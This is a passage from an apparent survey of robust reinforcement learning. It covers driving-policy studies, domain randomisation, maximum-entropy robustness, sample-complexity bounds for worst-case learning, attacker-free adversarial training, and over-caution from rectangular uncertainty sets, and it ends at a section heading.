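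These gains are modest. The gap between 3.28 and 2.92 per cent is about twice its standard error, and several other mixtures did equally well. Training on the hardest and easiest tenths together gave 2.94 per cent, and two schemes that adjusted the sampling to the policy's current errors gave 2.83 and 2.88. Focusing further on hard cases raised the failure rate, which reached 3.66 per cent for a policy trained on only the hardest 1 per cent. Bronstein and colleagues also tried distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the least favourable reweighting of the data within a set limit and so comes close to a worst-case objective. One of its mildest settings gave the 2.83 per cent result, and the most extreme gave 5.14, the second-worst figure in the study.

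### Adding a penalty for collisions

An imitation policy learns what experts do, and experts rarely show how to recover from a near-crash. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, also mostly at Waymo, therefore added a reward. Their policy maximised a weighted sum of two terms:

$$J(\pi) + \lambda\, L_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi)$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected return. The reward is zero in normal driving and turns negative when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge. $L_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi)$ is the average log probability the policy gives to the actions in the recorded data $\mathcal{D}$, so it is higher when the policy drives like the experts. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. In familiar traffic, both terms guide the policy. In situations with few or no recordings, the policy has to rely on the reward.

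Lu and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and the same difficulty model. They counted a test as a failure if the car hit something or left the road.

| Method | Training segments | Failures, all tests | Failures, hardest 1% of tests | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | All | 2.48% | 7.28% | 99.6% |
| Imitation only | Hardest tenth | 2.45% | 4.21% | 96.6% |
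| Reward only | All | 6.66% | 5.29% | 77.8% |
| Reward only | Hardest tenth | 5.60% | 4.33% | 71.1% |
| Imitation and reward | All | 3.35% | 3.72% | 95.3% |
| Imitation and reward | Hardest tenth | 2.81% | 2.59% | 87.6% |

Training the combined method on the hardest tenth of segments instead of all of them cut failures by 30 per cent on the hardest tests and by 16 per cent overall. Again there was a limit, since training on only the hardest 1 per cent gave about the same failure rates as training on all segments.

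Imitation alone failed least often across all tests, but the combined method failed least often by a wide margin on the hardest 1 per cent. Part of the difference on ordinary tests may arise because replayed vehicles cannot react to the car. Lu and colleagues sorted a sample of failures by type. In 15 of the combined method's 40 sampled failures, the car had departed from its recorded course and a replayed vehicle drove into it, compared with 6 of 40 for imitation alone. A real driver would have braked in at least some of these cases.

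The drop in route progress from 95 to 88 per cent may be due to the reward, which gave no credit for progress, rather than to worst-case training, which is often criticised for making agents too cautious. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car covered much more of its route with little loss of safety.

### Domain randomisation

Recorded driving contains hazards only as often as they happened. In a simulator, designers can make them as common as they like, and domain randomisation is the usual way to do it. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, give an unusually complete recipe from a driving project at Apple. In outline it goes like this:

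1. List what might differ in deployment and set a range for each item. In the Apple simulator, vehicles were 0.8 to 7 metres long, and their response to the throttle and steering ranged from 0.8 to 1.25 times normal. Stretching, skewing and flipping eight maps gave 128 variants.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every item. The simulator placed up to 150 road users at random with random destinations. Red lights lasted anything from 0.3 to 10 seconds, and in a fifth of episodes no traffic lights worked.
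3. Add faults that the policy can't foresee. Up to 5 per cent of road users occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent braked sharply for no reason.
4. Run the current policy in a large number of these episodes and record the rewards.
5. Update the policy to raise its average return over all of them, then go back to step 2.

The simulator also randomised the weights in each driver's reward, which produced some very cautious drivers and a few willing to drive against the traffic. Each driver could observe only its own weights, so it had to drive without knowing what kind of driver was coming towards it.

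The range of training scenarios can affect what a policy learns in unexpected ways. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept red lights short in training because a discounted agent's reward for arriving shrinks as it waits, which gives it a reason to run a long light. Their policy still learned to wait at lights much longer than any it had trained on.

Domain randomisation makes a policy robust by optimising its average performance over varied conditions. A robot that can't tell whether the pavement is slippery has to drive in a way that works tolerably either way. But the objective is still an average, which is why Eysenbach and Levine (2021) distinguish domain randomisation from robust reinforcement learning in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. The training ranges have to include the conditions of deployment, or conditions with the same effect, and harmful combinations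 have to occur often enough to affect the average. Suppose a robot fails only when four independent parameters, perhaps load, friction, slope and battery charge, are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. Uniform sampling produces that combination in 1 episode in 10,000, so the failure has little effect on the average, as in the runaway child example, even though all four ranges were wide enough.

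### Protection from random actions

Designers can also vary the agent's behaviour and leave the environment alone. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does this with a bonus for acting unpredictably:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\bigr)\right]$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy's choice in state $s_t$. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

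Researchers had long suspected that maximum-entropy policies were robust, and Eysenbach and Levine proved that in a certain sense they are. They first showed that, for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, the maximum-entropy score equals the policy's worst-case return over a particular set of altered rewards.

One of their examples has two actions, worth 2 and 1. Suppose an adversary may replace these with any values $r_1$ and $r_2$ that satisfy

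$$e^{2-r_1} + e^{1-r_2} \le 2$$

The original rewards only just satisfy this constraint, so the adversary can lower one reward only by raising the other. If the agent always takes the better action, the adversary cuts that action's reward to about 1.31 and raises the reward for the action the agent never takes. With $\alpha = 1$, the maximum-entropy policy takes the better action 73 per cent of the time. The adversary can then do no better than make both actions worth 1.62, so the agent earns 1.62 whichever it takes. With the original rewards, however, this policy averages 1.73, while always taking the better action earns 2.

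For changes in dynamics the guarantee is weaker, and it requires training on a different reward. If the designers want a high return under reward $r$, which must be positive, they train on a pessimistic version:

$$\bar r = \tfrac{1}{T}\log r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}[s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t]$$

$T$ is the number of steps in an episode. Because of the logarithm, a fall in reward from 1 to 0.1 counts as much as a fall from 10 to 1, so the policy avoids steps that earn almost nothing. The entropy term favours places where the next state is already unpredictable. Eysenbach and Levine then prove that

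$$\min_{\tilde p \in \tilde{\mathcal P}(\pi)} J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;\tilde p, r) \;\ge\; \exp\bigl(J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;p,\bar r) + \log T\bigr)$$

$J_{\text{MaxEnt}}$ is the maximum-entropy score, $p$ the training dynamics and $\tilde{\mathcal P}(\pi)$ the set of altered dynamics. A designer can raise the right-hand side by ordinary training in the nominal environment, which raises the lower bound on the worst case on the left. The adversary has a budget for altering the dynamics, which it can use for large changes in a few states or small changes in many. The policy can withstand a budget at least as large as the total entropy of its actions over an episode, so a larger entropy bonus gives more protection.

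That guarantee requires no adversary in the training loop, but raising a lower bound on worst-case performance doesn't necessarily find the policy with the best worst case. The pessimistic reward is also hard to compute unless the environment is equally random everywhere. The protected set differs from the sets that robust control normally uses, and Eysenbach and Levine warn that these policies may not be robust over the usual sets. A seemingly stronger result in the earlier paper *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) is that for any set of reward functions, some reward exists for which maximum-entropy training finds the policy with the best worst case. But the proof constructs that reward from the policy itself, so designers would have to solve the robust problem first.

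Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal. The ordinary policy always used the same route, and it almost always hit an obstacle that they added after training. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes, and some of them still worked. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the most damaging position of the hole. Both policies coped with small shifts, only the maximum-entropy policy coped with shifts of 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and both failed beyond that. When they changed the masses of simulated robots, the maximum-entropy policy did at least as well as two purpose-built adversarial methods. These benefits appeared only with a large entropy coefficient.

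Maximum-entropy training doesn't require a wide range of scenarios, but the training environment must offer several ways to succeed. A delivery robot that has practised four routes can cope with a closed pavement, but random steering won't teach it about children if the simulator has none. The reward-only driver in Lu and colleagues' study used a maximum-entropy algorithm with an ordinary reward and had the highest failure rate of the three methods on the full set of tests.

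### Self-play on a very large scale

The strongest evidence for ordinary training comes from Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who combined domain randomisation with self-play. Copies of one policy controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in their simulator, so the traffic improved as the policy did. A full run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

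The policy was trained without any human driving data. It still beat the best previous results on three driving benchmarks, each set by a system built or trained specifically for that benchmark. On the benchmark based on Waymo recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a rule-based car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with two road users already overlapping.

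The policy needed a lot of practice to learn difficult manoeuvres. In one test, an obstruction closed all but one lane of a motorway, and the policy could merge reliably from every lane only after about 90 million kilometres of driving. In another, three streams of traffic had to merge into one without traffic lights, and the policy succeeded reliably only at the end of the full training run.

Even so, the algorithm learned mostly from unusual situations. After each batch, it compared what happened with a second network's predictions and discarded the steps where the two nearly matched, on average about 80 per cent of them. This more than doubled the training speed, and tests suggested that it also made the policy more robust. The discarded steps would have contributed almost nothing to an update, so the objective is still roughly the average return. The filter reduces the computation needed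 to learn from rare events, but it doesn't give a rare event more weight than its frequency and reward imply.

The project's best-known figure is 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. It comes from the same simulator, with less noise than in training, more frequent control decisions and every driver set to put safety first. It is weak evidence of how the policy would do among drivers with other habits.

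Self-play can produce driving habits that differ from people's, which *SPACeR* (2025) names as one of the main obstacles to using it on real roads. Squeezing through small gaps, for example, works in a simulator where every driver does it. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, found that very little human data can greatly reduce this problem. They trained a small imitation network on 30 minutes of human driving, then penalised the self-play policy for straying from that network's action probabilities. Among replayed human drivers, collisions that were the policy's fault fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent of test scenes, and the remaining collisions were much less severe. However, the policy left the road more often, in 1.4 per cent of scenes instead of 0.6, so the share of scenes it completed without any failure hardly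 changed. It also took much longer to reach its destination.

In the same study, Cornelisse and colleagues measured how varied the training scenes need to be for self-play. They trained policies on road layouts and starting positions from different numbers of recorded scenes, then tested them on the 200 most interactive of 10,000 new scenes, which had a lot of merging, yielding and busy junctions. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision that was the policy's fault.

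| Training scenes | No human data | 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

Training on 10,000 scenes instead of 10 removed more than nine-tenths of these collisions, but adding another 40,000 scenes removed none. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the scenes themselves, which last only nine seconds and seldom bring road users into each other's way. A policy can therefore train on tens of thousands of scenes and get little practice at contested junctions. They suggest giving more weight to scenes the policy finds difficult, adding noise and inattentive drivers, and fine-tuning on adversarial traffic. The policy can learn from adversarial traffic only if a good driver could still have avoided the crash.

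## Does worst-case training need more samples?

In theory, a policy that has to work in many environments sometimes needs less data than a policy for one, and sometimes more. This depends on the shape and size of the uncertainty set, and on whether the agent can practise in any state or only in those it reaches. With neural networks, the usual methods also have to train an adversary, which adds to the training required.

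### Counting samples

A sample is one observed transition, in which the agent takes an action in some state and the environment returns the next state. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of samples it needs to find, with high probability, a policy within a stated distance $\varepsilon$ of the best one.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, calculated this number for problems small enough to store in a table, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1. They assumed access to a generative model, a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a next state drawn from the nominal probabilities. The delivery robot's designers could use one to put the simulated robot on a kerb with a nearly flat battery, tell it to drive forward, and repeat this a thousand times.

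The algorithm tries every action in every state equally often and uses the observed frequencies as estimates of the nominal transition probabilities. It then runs robust value iteration with an uncertainty set centred on those estimates. All the data comes from the nominal environment, so a standard learner could use the same data and would differ only in its goal.

### Total variation and chi-squared

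Ignoring constants and logarithms, standard learning needs about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. The quantity $L = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 it is 100. For an uncertainty set of radius $\sigma$ in total variation, Shi and colleagues found that worst-case learning needs about

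$$L^2 \times \min\{L,\, 1/\sigma\} \times \frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. This is never more than the standard number, and it is less once $\sigma$ exceeds $1-\gamma$. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better.

The chi-squared divergence is another way to measure how far altered probabilities $p$ are from nominal ones $q$:

$$\chi^2(p,q) = \sum_{s'} \frac{(p(s')-q(s'))^2}{q(s')}$$

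For a chi-squared set, $SA(1+\sigma)/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ samples are enough. When $\sigma$ is near 1, this matches the minimum that any algorithm needs.

The table gives the number of samples per state-action pair when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, which is 1 per cent of the highest possible return.

| Goal | Samples per state and action | Compared with standard learning |
|---|---|---|
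| Best nominal return | 1,000,000 | |
| Worst case, total variation, radius 0.01 | 1,000,000 | The same |
| Worst case, total variation, radius 0.1 | 100,000 | 10 times fewer |
| Worst case, total variation, radius 0.5 | 20,000 | 50 times fewer |
| Worst case, chi-squared, radius near 1 | 100,000,000 | 100 times more |

Total-variation and chi-squared radii are on different scales. For the street crossing with a 0.1 probability of failure, a total-variation radius of 0.1 allows failure probabilities up to 0.2, while a chi-squared radius of 1 allows probabilities up to 0.4.

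For other chi-squared radii, the known lower and upper bounds on the number of samples needed are far apart. At a radius of 10, at least about 70,000 samples per state and action are needed, and about 1.1 billion are known to be enough. The standard requirement lies between these bounds and far from both, so worst-case training at this radius could need either fewer or more samples than standard training.

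The results also apply to a fixed dataset, provided that it covers every state-action pair. The rarest pair then determines how many records the algorithm needs. If that pair makes up one record in a million, the algorithm needs about as many records as it would need samples in a problem with a million pairs. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) still cites the total-variation result as the best possible rate for one agent, and addresses the faster growth in sample requirements that can occur when several agents act.

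### Why a total-variation adversary saves samples

At every step, an adversary with a total-variation radius of $\sigma$ can divert the robot to the worst state with probability $\sigma$, wherever it would otherwise have gone. Even a robot in the best possible state therefore keeps its advantage for only about $1/\sigma$ steps on average, or ten steps at a radius of 0.1, so planning a hundred steps ahead is of little use.

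A short calculation makes this precise. Let $M$ be the highest worst-case value of any state and $m$ the lowest. From the best state, the robot earns at most 1 now, and the adversary can hold the average value of the next state to $(1-\sigma)M + \sigma m$. From the worst state, it gets at least $\gamma m$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$M-m \le 1+\gamma(1-\sigma)(M-m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad M-m \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\sigma)}$$

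With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $\sigma$ at 0.1, the best and worst states differ in value by at most 9.2, whereas without an adversary they could differ by 100. An error in an estimated transition probability matters only to the extent that the possible next states differ in value, so the learner can use rougher estimates when the spread is smaller. Shi and colleagues use a slightly looser version of this limit in their proof, where the number of samples is proportional to the spread.

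A chi-squared adversary can't do this everywhere, because a chi-squared set, like a Kullback-Leibler one, excludes outcomes that never occur in the nominal environment. Some advantages are therefore permanent, and whether the robot gains them can matter a lot.

For example, suppose a wheel is stuck in a drain. The robot earns nothing while it is stuck. Once free, it earns 1 per step, and in the nominal environment it never gets stuck again. Rocking the wheel frees it with probability 0.50 at each attempt, and spinning it works with probability 0.51. These are the values of the stuck state with a discount factor of 0.99:

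| | Rocking | Spinning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal environment | 98.02 | 98.06 | 0.04 |
| Worst case, total variation, radius 0.5 | 0 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Worst case, chi-squared, radius 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The chi-squared and total variation adversaries can each cut the chance of success to zero for rocking the wheel and to about 0.01 for spinning it. A robot that rocks the wheel therefore never gets free, while one that spins it gets free after about a hundred attempts. Under chi-squared, the robot stays free once it gets out, so choosing to spin rather than rock is worth 50 points. Under total variation, the adversary can put the robot back in the drain with probability one half at the next step, so getting free is worth little.

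Telling 0.50 from 0.51 takes roughly 10,000 attempts at each manoeuvre. A standard learner that accepts an error of 1 doesn't need to run the experiment, since either manoeuvre is good enough. In this problem, standard learning is therefore easier than worst-case learning, even under total variation. This is consistent with the formulas, which compare the hardest problems of a given size, so adding a total-variation adversary can still make a particular problem harder.

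### What the saving is worth

In the standard formula, $\varepsilon$ is the allowed gap from the best nominal return, and in the worst-case formula it is the allowed gap from the best worst-case return. The slow delivery policy from the earlier example, Careful, has the best worst-case return of the three candidates but averages 36 points less than Fast. A worst-case learner that finds a policy like Careful with a tenth of the data has therefore not solved the same problem as a standard learner that finds Fast.

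The same $\varepsilon$ can also be a less demanding target in the worst-case problem. At a radius of 0.1, states differ in worst-case value by at most about 9, so an error of 1 is more than a tenth of the range. In the standard problem, it may be only a hundredth. If the designers reduce $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 to get roughly the same relative accuracy, the worst-case learner needs 10 million samples per state and action, ten times as many as the standard learner needs for an error of 1.

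At a radius of 1, the total-variation set contains every possible set of transition probabilities, and the learner needs no transition data. The adversary can send the robot to the worst state whatever action the robot takes, so the best policy is to take the action with the highest immediate reward. The same effect explains part of the reduction in samples needed at smaller radii, because the robot's knowledge of its surroundings can help it less as the adversary gains power.

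### Learning without a generative model

A robot on a real pavement can't choose its next state, which depends on its actions and the pavement. It starts at the depot, and many simulators likewise start each episode from a fixed position. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024, not the group behind the Waymo study) proved in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that some worst-case problems are impossible to learn under these conditions, even though a generative model, which can sample from any state, would make them easy.

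The example has two states and lasts three steps. The agent earns 1 per step in the good state and nothing in the bad one. It starts in the good state, and in the nominal environment it stays there whatever it does. In the bad state, one of two actions is more likely to bring it back, but the agent doesn't know which. A total-variation adversary can send it from the good state to the bad one with probability $\sigma$. The best worst-case policy must therefore choose correctly in the bad state, which the agent never visits in training.

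Suppose the right action works with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.4, and the radius is 0.2. Choosing the wrong action lowers the worst-case return by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.08 per episode. Even after a million episodes, the agent can only guess which action is right. Exploring more doesn't help, because no action leads to the bad state. With a generative model, a few dozen trials of each action in that state would be enough to identify the right one.

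Lu and colleagues call this problem the curse of support shift. It remains even if the bad state is very rare rather than impossible to reach. If the agent slips into it with probability $2^{-H}$ at each step, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with $H$. For episodes of 50 steps, that probability is about one in $10^{15}$ per step.

The problem becomes learnable under total variation if the lowest worst-case value of any state is exactly zero, a condition they call vanishing minimal value. One way to meet it is to have a fail-state, which the agent can't leave and where it earns nothing. A robot lying broken in the road is an example. The adversary does the most damage by diverting the robot there, and the robot doesn't need to learn what to do in that state because nothing it does makes any difference. Under this condition, their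 algorithm needs about

$$\min\left\{H,\frac{1}{\sigma}\right\}\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, which again falls as the radius grows.

Some problems meet this condition naturally. Lu and colleagues apply their algorithm to a warehouse with uncertain demand, where the fail-state stands for a backlog of orders beyond a set limit. But adding a fail-state to a problem that lacks one changes the problem. In the two-state example, the adversary would then send the agent to the fail-state and never to the bad state, so it would no longer matter which action leads back from the bad state. Similarly, if designers are worried that a robot will fall into a ditch it could climb out of, making total breakdown the worst case won't teach the robot how to get out of the ditch.

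He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, found a more general condition. They divide how often a policy visits a state under the worst-case dynamics by how often it visits that state under the nominal dynamics. If the robot ends up in the ditch in 1 in 10 worst-case episodes and 1 in 1,000 training episodes, the ratio is 100. The supremal visitation ratio is the largest such ratio over all policies, states and time steps. In ordinary learning it is 1, since the two environments are the same.

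The number of episodes their algorithm needs grows in proportion to this ratio, and they proved that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. They also constructed problems with $A$ actions in which the ratio is $2^{2A}$, or about a million for ten actions. Fail-states help because, under total variation, moving to any other state is never more likely in the worst case than in training. This doesn't hold for chi-squared and Kullback-Leibler sets, so He and colleagues assume a moderate ratio instead. But designers can't calculate the ratio beforehand if they don't know the dynamics.

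A guarantee that learning will eventually succeed may also be useless in practice. *ORVIT* (2025) proves that the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero for both chi-squared and Kullback-Leibler sets. For chi-squared sets, the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to $1+\sigma$. For Kullback-Leibler sets, the bound contains the factor $e^{2H^2}$, which is nearly $10^{87}$ for a ten-step episode ($H = 10$). This is an upper limit, so learning may be much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it will be.

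If the designers can reset their simulator to any state, the practical remedy is to start some episodes in states that nominal episodes rarely reach. The driving simulator of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues does some of this by placing traffic randomly. The designers still have to think of starting episodes in the ditch, and if the robot trained on a real pavement, someone would have to put it there.

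### The cost of training an attacker

These results are for tabular methods, so they don't predict how much data a neural network needs. In deep reinforcement learning, much of the extra data comes from the episodes that methods such as ATLA have to collect to train the adversary. The adversary's task can also be harder than the policy's. In the simulated four-legged ant, ATLA's adversary has to choose 111 false sensor values at every step.

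WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) doesn't train an attacker. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, start from the fact that false observations can hurt the agent only by changing its actions. If the designers know which actions an attacker could induce in each state, they can estimate the damage from ordinary experience. The method adds these steps to normal training:

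1. For each state, calculate limits on the policy network's output over all permitted false observations. If the robot's position reading can be 10 centimetres off, its steering might range from 2 to 5 degrees left.
2. Train a second value network, the worst-attack critic, on transitions that the agent has already collected. It assumes that in every future state the attacker will induce the most damaging action within those limits.
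3. Update the policy to raise a weighted sum of its ordinary value and this worst-case value.
4. Penalise the policy for changing its action when the observation changes slightly, with a larger penalty in states where a wrong action would cost more.

The critic's target in step 2 is

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the recorded next state, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions the attacker could make the agent take there, and $\underline{Q}$ is the critic's estimate. This resembles the robust Bellman equation, except that the attacker picks the agent's next action and does not change the transition probabilities. Liang and colleagues proved that repeating the update, if it is computed exactly, gives the policy's true worst-case value under these attacks.

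In practice, the limits in step 1 are slightly too wide, so the calculation includes some actions that no permitted observation could induce. An exact solution would therefore give a lower bound on the worst-case return, whereas a trained attacker gives an upper bound. But the critic is a neural network and makes errors, so its estimate isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound.

They tested the method on simulated robots, building on PPO, a widely used training algorithm. The table compares their method with ATLA, with PA-ATLA (whose attacker chooses a bad action and then calculates a false observation to induce it), and with SA-PPO, which uses only a penalty like the one in step 4. The reward shown is the average under the most damaging of five kinds of attack.

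| Method | Hopper: steps | Hopper: hours | Hopper: lowest reward | Ant: steps | Ant: hours | Ant: lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 2.0m | 3.0 | 856 | 10.0m | 8.9 | −1,296 |
| ATLA | 5.0m | 5.6 | 1,232 | 10.0m | 12.8 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 5.0m | 5.2 | 1,529 | 10.0m | 12.3 | 2,986 |
| WocaR-RL | 2.0m | 2.3 | 2,390 | 7.5m | 8.7 | 3,164 |

On the one-legged hopper, WocaR-RL used 60 per cent fewer steps and less than half the time of the methods with trained attackers. On the ant, it used 25 per cent fewer steps and about 30 per cent less time. It needed no more steps than ordinary PPO, which ran for 2 million steps on the hopper and 10 million on the ant.

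Some of the reduction in samples on the hopper may reflect how long Liang and colleagues chose to run the other methods. When they stopped PA-ATLA at 2 million steps, its lowest reward was 1,458, barely below its result after 5 million. On the ant, though, stopping at 7.5 million steps cut the lowest reward from 2,986 to 1,765. In video games, they compared WocaR-RL with methods that also don't train an attacker, and it took 18 hours, one hour more than the fastest of them.

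The trade-off with routine performance remains even when training uses fewer samples. On the half-cheetah, WocaR-RL averaged a reward of 6,032 without attacks, compared with 7,117 for ordinary PPO. Giving more weight to the worst-case value in step 3 raised the reward under attack and lowered the reward without it.

A later comparison was much less favourable to WocaR-RL. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, reimplemented these methods and trained each for 2 million steps. On the half-cheetah, WocaR-RL took 2.1 times as long to train as ordinary PPO, almost the same as ATLA, and PA-ATLA took 3.9 times as long. WocaR-RL also had the lowest worst-case reward of the six robust methods on all three robots they tested. On the half-cheetah it scored −89 against its strongest attacker, whereas Liang and colleagues had reported 4,269.

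The difference has several possible causes. Andam and colleagues left out the penalty in step 4 to test each method's main idea separately, and they used a simpler network. They also tested every policy against 2,328 trained attackers, many more than the original study's 100 for each type of learned attack. Liang and colleagues had found that their method still did well without the penalty, so the two studies' results conflict on how much the worst-attack critic contributes. The critic avoids collecting samples for an attacker, but it is unclear how much robustness it provides by itself.

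Andam and colleagues also propose a method, Advis, that needs neither an attacker nor a critic for the worst case. It reweights recorded episodes according to how likely a misled policy would have been to take the same actions. If an attack would halve the probability of a recorded action, that action contributes a factor of one half. These factors multiply across steps, so the weight can become tiny or enormous over a long episode. Advis therefore uses short stretches of each episode. With similar batch sizes, it took 1.4 times as long as PPO on the half-cheetah, and it had the highest worst-case reward on all three robots.

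Checking the result can take far more computing time than training. Testing the six robust methods against all the learned attackers took about 8,300 processor-hours for each simulated robot, or nearly a year on a single processor core.

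## Why are worst-case policies often too cautious, and what reduces the caution?

Worst-case training can make a robot slow down beside a busy kerb, which may be a reasonable trade of a little speed for safety. It can also make a robot refuse to leave the depot because every street might be icy at once, giving up its whole return to avoid something that can't happen. This excess caution can come from the shape or size of the uncertainty set, from an adversary too strong for the agent to learn from, or, when the agent learns from recorded data, from how it treats actions that nobody tried.

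### One wind and two legs

Suppose a delivery drone carries a parcel east to one customer each day, returns to the depot, and then carries another parcel west. A strong wind blows all day from the west or the east, but the designers don't know which. A loaded drone can complete its delivery if the wind is behind it but has to turn back if the wind is against it. An empty drone can always get home. Each delivered parcel earns 10, and keeping the drone indoors for the day earns 4 in saved wear.

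| | Eastward leg | Westward leg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind from the west | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wind from the east | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Rectangular worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flying earns 10 points whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular uncertainty set lets the adversary choose the wind separately for each leg, so the drone meets a headwind both times and flying seems to be worth nothing. The max-min policy therefore keeps the drone indoors and earns 6 points a day less than it would by flying, even though the drone would never actually meet a headwind on both legs.

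The rectangular set correctly allows either leg to fail, but it also allows both to fail in the same round, which is impossible. The error is larger in longer rounds. With ten legs in alternating directions, flying earns 50 in either wind, but the worst case under the rectangular set is still 0.

### How much a rectangular set adds

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use geometry to show how quickly this gets worse. If the designers limit the total squared error across all the transition probabilities, the permitted errors form a ball, and a rectangular set that contains the ball has to be more like a cube. A circle fills 79 per cent of the square around it and a sphere fills 52 per cent of its cube, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25 per cent of its cube. Kumar and colleagues prove that the share falls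 exponentially with the number of states. Most of the added volume is near the corners, where many probabilities are badly wrong at the same time.

The worst case depends on how far the set extends in the harmful direction, not on its volume alone. That distance also grows. Suppose 100 probabilities can each be wrong by up to one unit, and each unit of error lowers the robot's score by 1 point. If the limits are separate, the adversary can set every error to one unit, and the robot loses 100 points. If the squared errors can total at most 1, the adversary does best with an error of 0.1 in each probability, and the robot loses 10 points.

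Designers who build the set from data have the same problem. An interval of about two standard errors either side of an estimate contains the true value 95 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent sure that 1,000 such intervals all contain their true values, designers using the standard correction widen each to about four standard errors either side. The rectangular worst case then puts all 1,000 errors at their limits in the most harmful direction, which would almost never happen by chance. According to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023), the sets that make the best use of limited data are often not rectangular. The preferred shape in classical statistics is an ellipsoid, which, like the ball, allows a large error in one place only if the others are small.

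### What coupled sets cost

The obvious remedy is a coupled set, which links the unknowns as they are linked in reality. For the drone, the set has two members, a west wind and an east wind, so the designers can test every policy in both. With many linked unknowns, finding the worst case for even one policy is NP-hard in general, so researchers have looked for special kinds of coupled set that are easier to handle.

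To make policies less conservative, researchers introduced alternatives to rectangular uncertainty sets, including the factor model, in which a few shared factors, such as the weather, drive all the transitions. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, without any assumption about the rewards, dynamic programming works only for rectangular sets. An extra assumption may extend it to several other kinds, including the factor model, but the calculation then always reduces to one over a rectangular set, which removes much of the reason for using these alternatives.

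Kumar and colleagues found sets with one overall limit, such as the ball, more promising. They describe an adversary that divides a total budget among the states and actions, then uses each share separately, as in a rectangular set. The ball is therefore a union of infinitely many small rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget, and the worst case for each of them is easier to calculate.

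Kumar and colleagues also use an earlier result, which shows that the adversary can do the most damage by shifting probability from the same good next states to the same bad ones for every state and action, varying only the amount. In a problem with 100 states and 4 actions, the adversary then has to choose about 500 numbers instead of the 40,000 in the full table of transition probabilities. They used this result to build an algorithm for evaluating a policy, which did much better than brute-force search.

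The known proof of hardness relies on sets with many separate constraints, so it doesn't apply to a set with only one. The problem could still be hard for such a set, and Kumar and colleagues call these sets only potentially tractable. Their algorithm evaluates a fixed policy, so training would have to repeat the evaluation after each update. The algorithm also assumes a radius small enough to keep every altered probability between 0 and 1, which is hard to satisfy if the nominal environment rules out some transitions, as most do.

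*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* presents a method guaranteed to find the best policy. Because the general problem is NP-hard, the method isn't guaranteed to do so in reasonable time on every large problem.

In practice, designers often avoid the general problem by describing the environment with a few physical quantities and holding them fixed throughout an episode. IWOCS, the search method of Zouitine and colleagues, does this with mass and friction. An adversary that must choose one wind for the whole day can't create a headwind on both legs of a round trip, so the policy doesn't have to prepare for that. The search can still miss the worst value, which may be part of the reason the policy is less cautious.

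### Counting more than the single worst case
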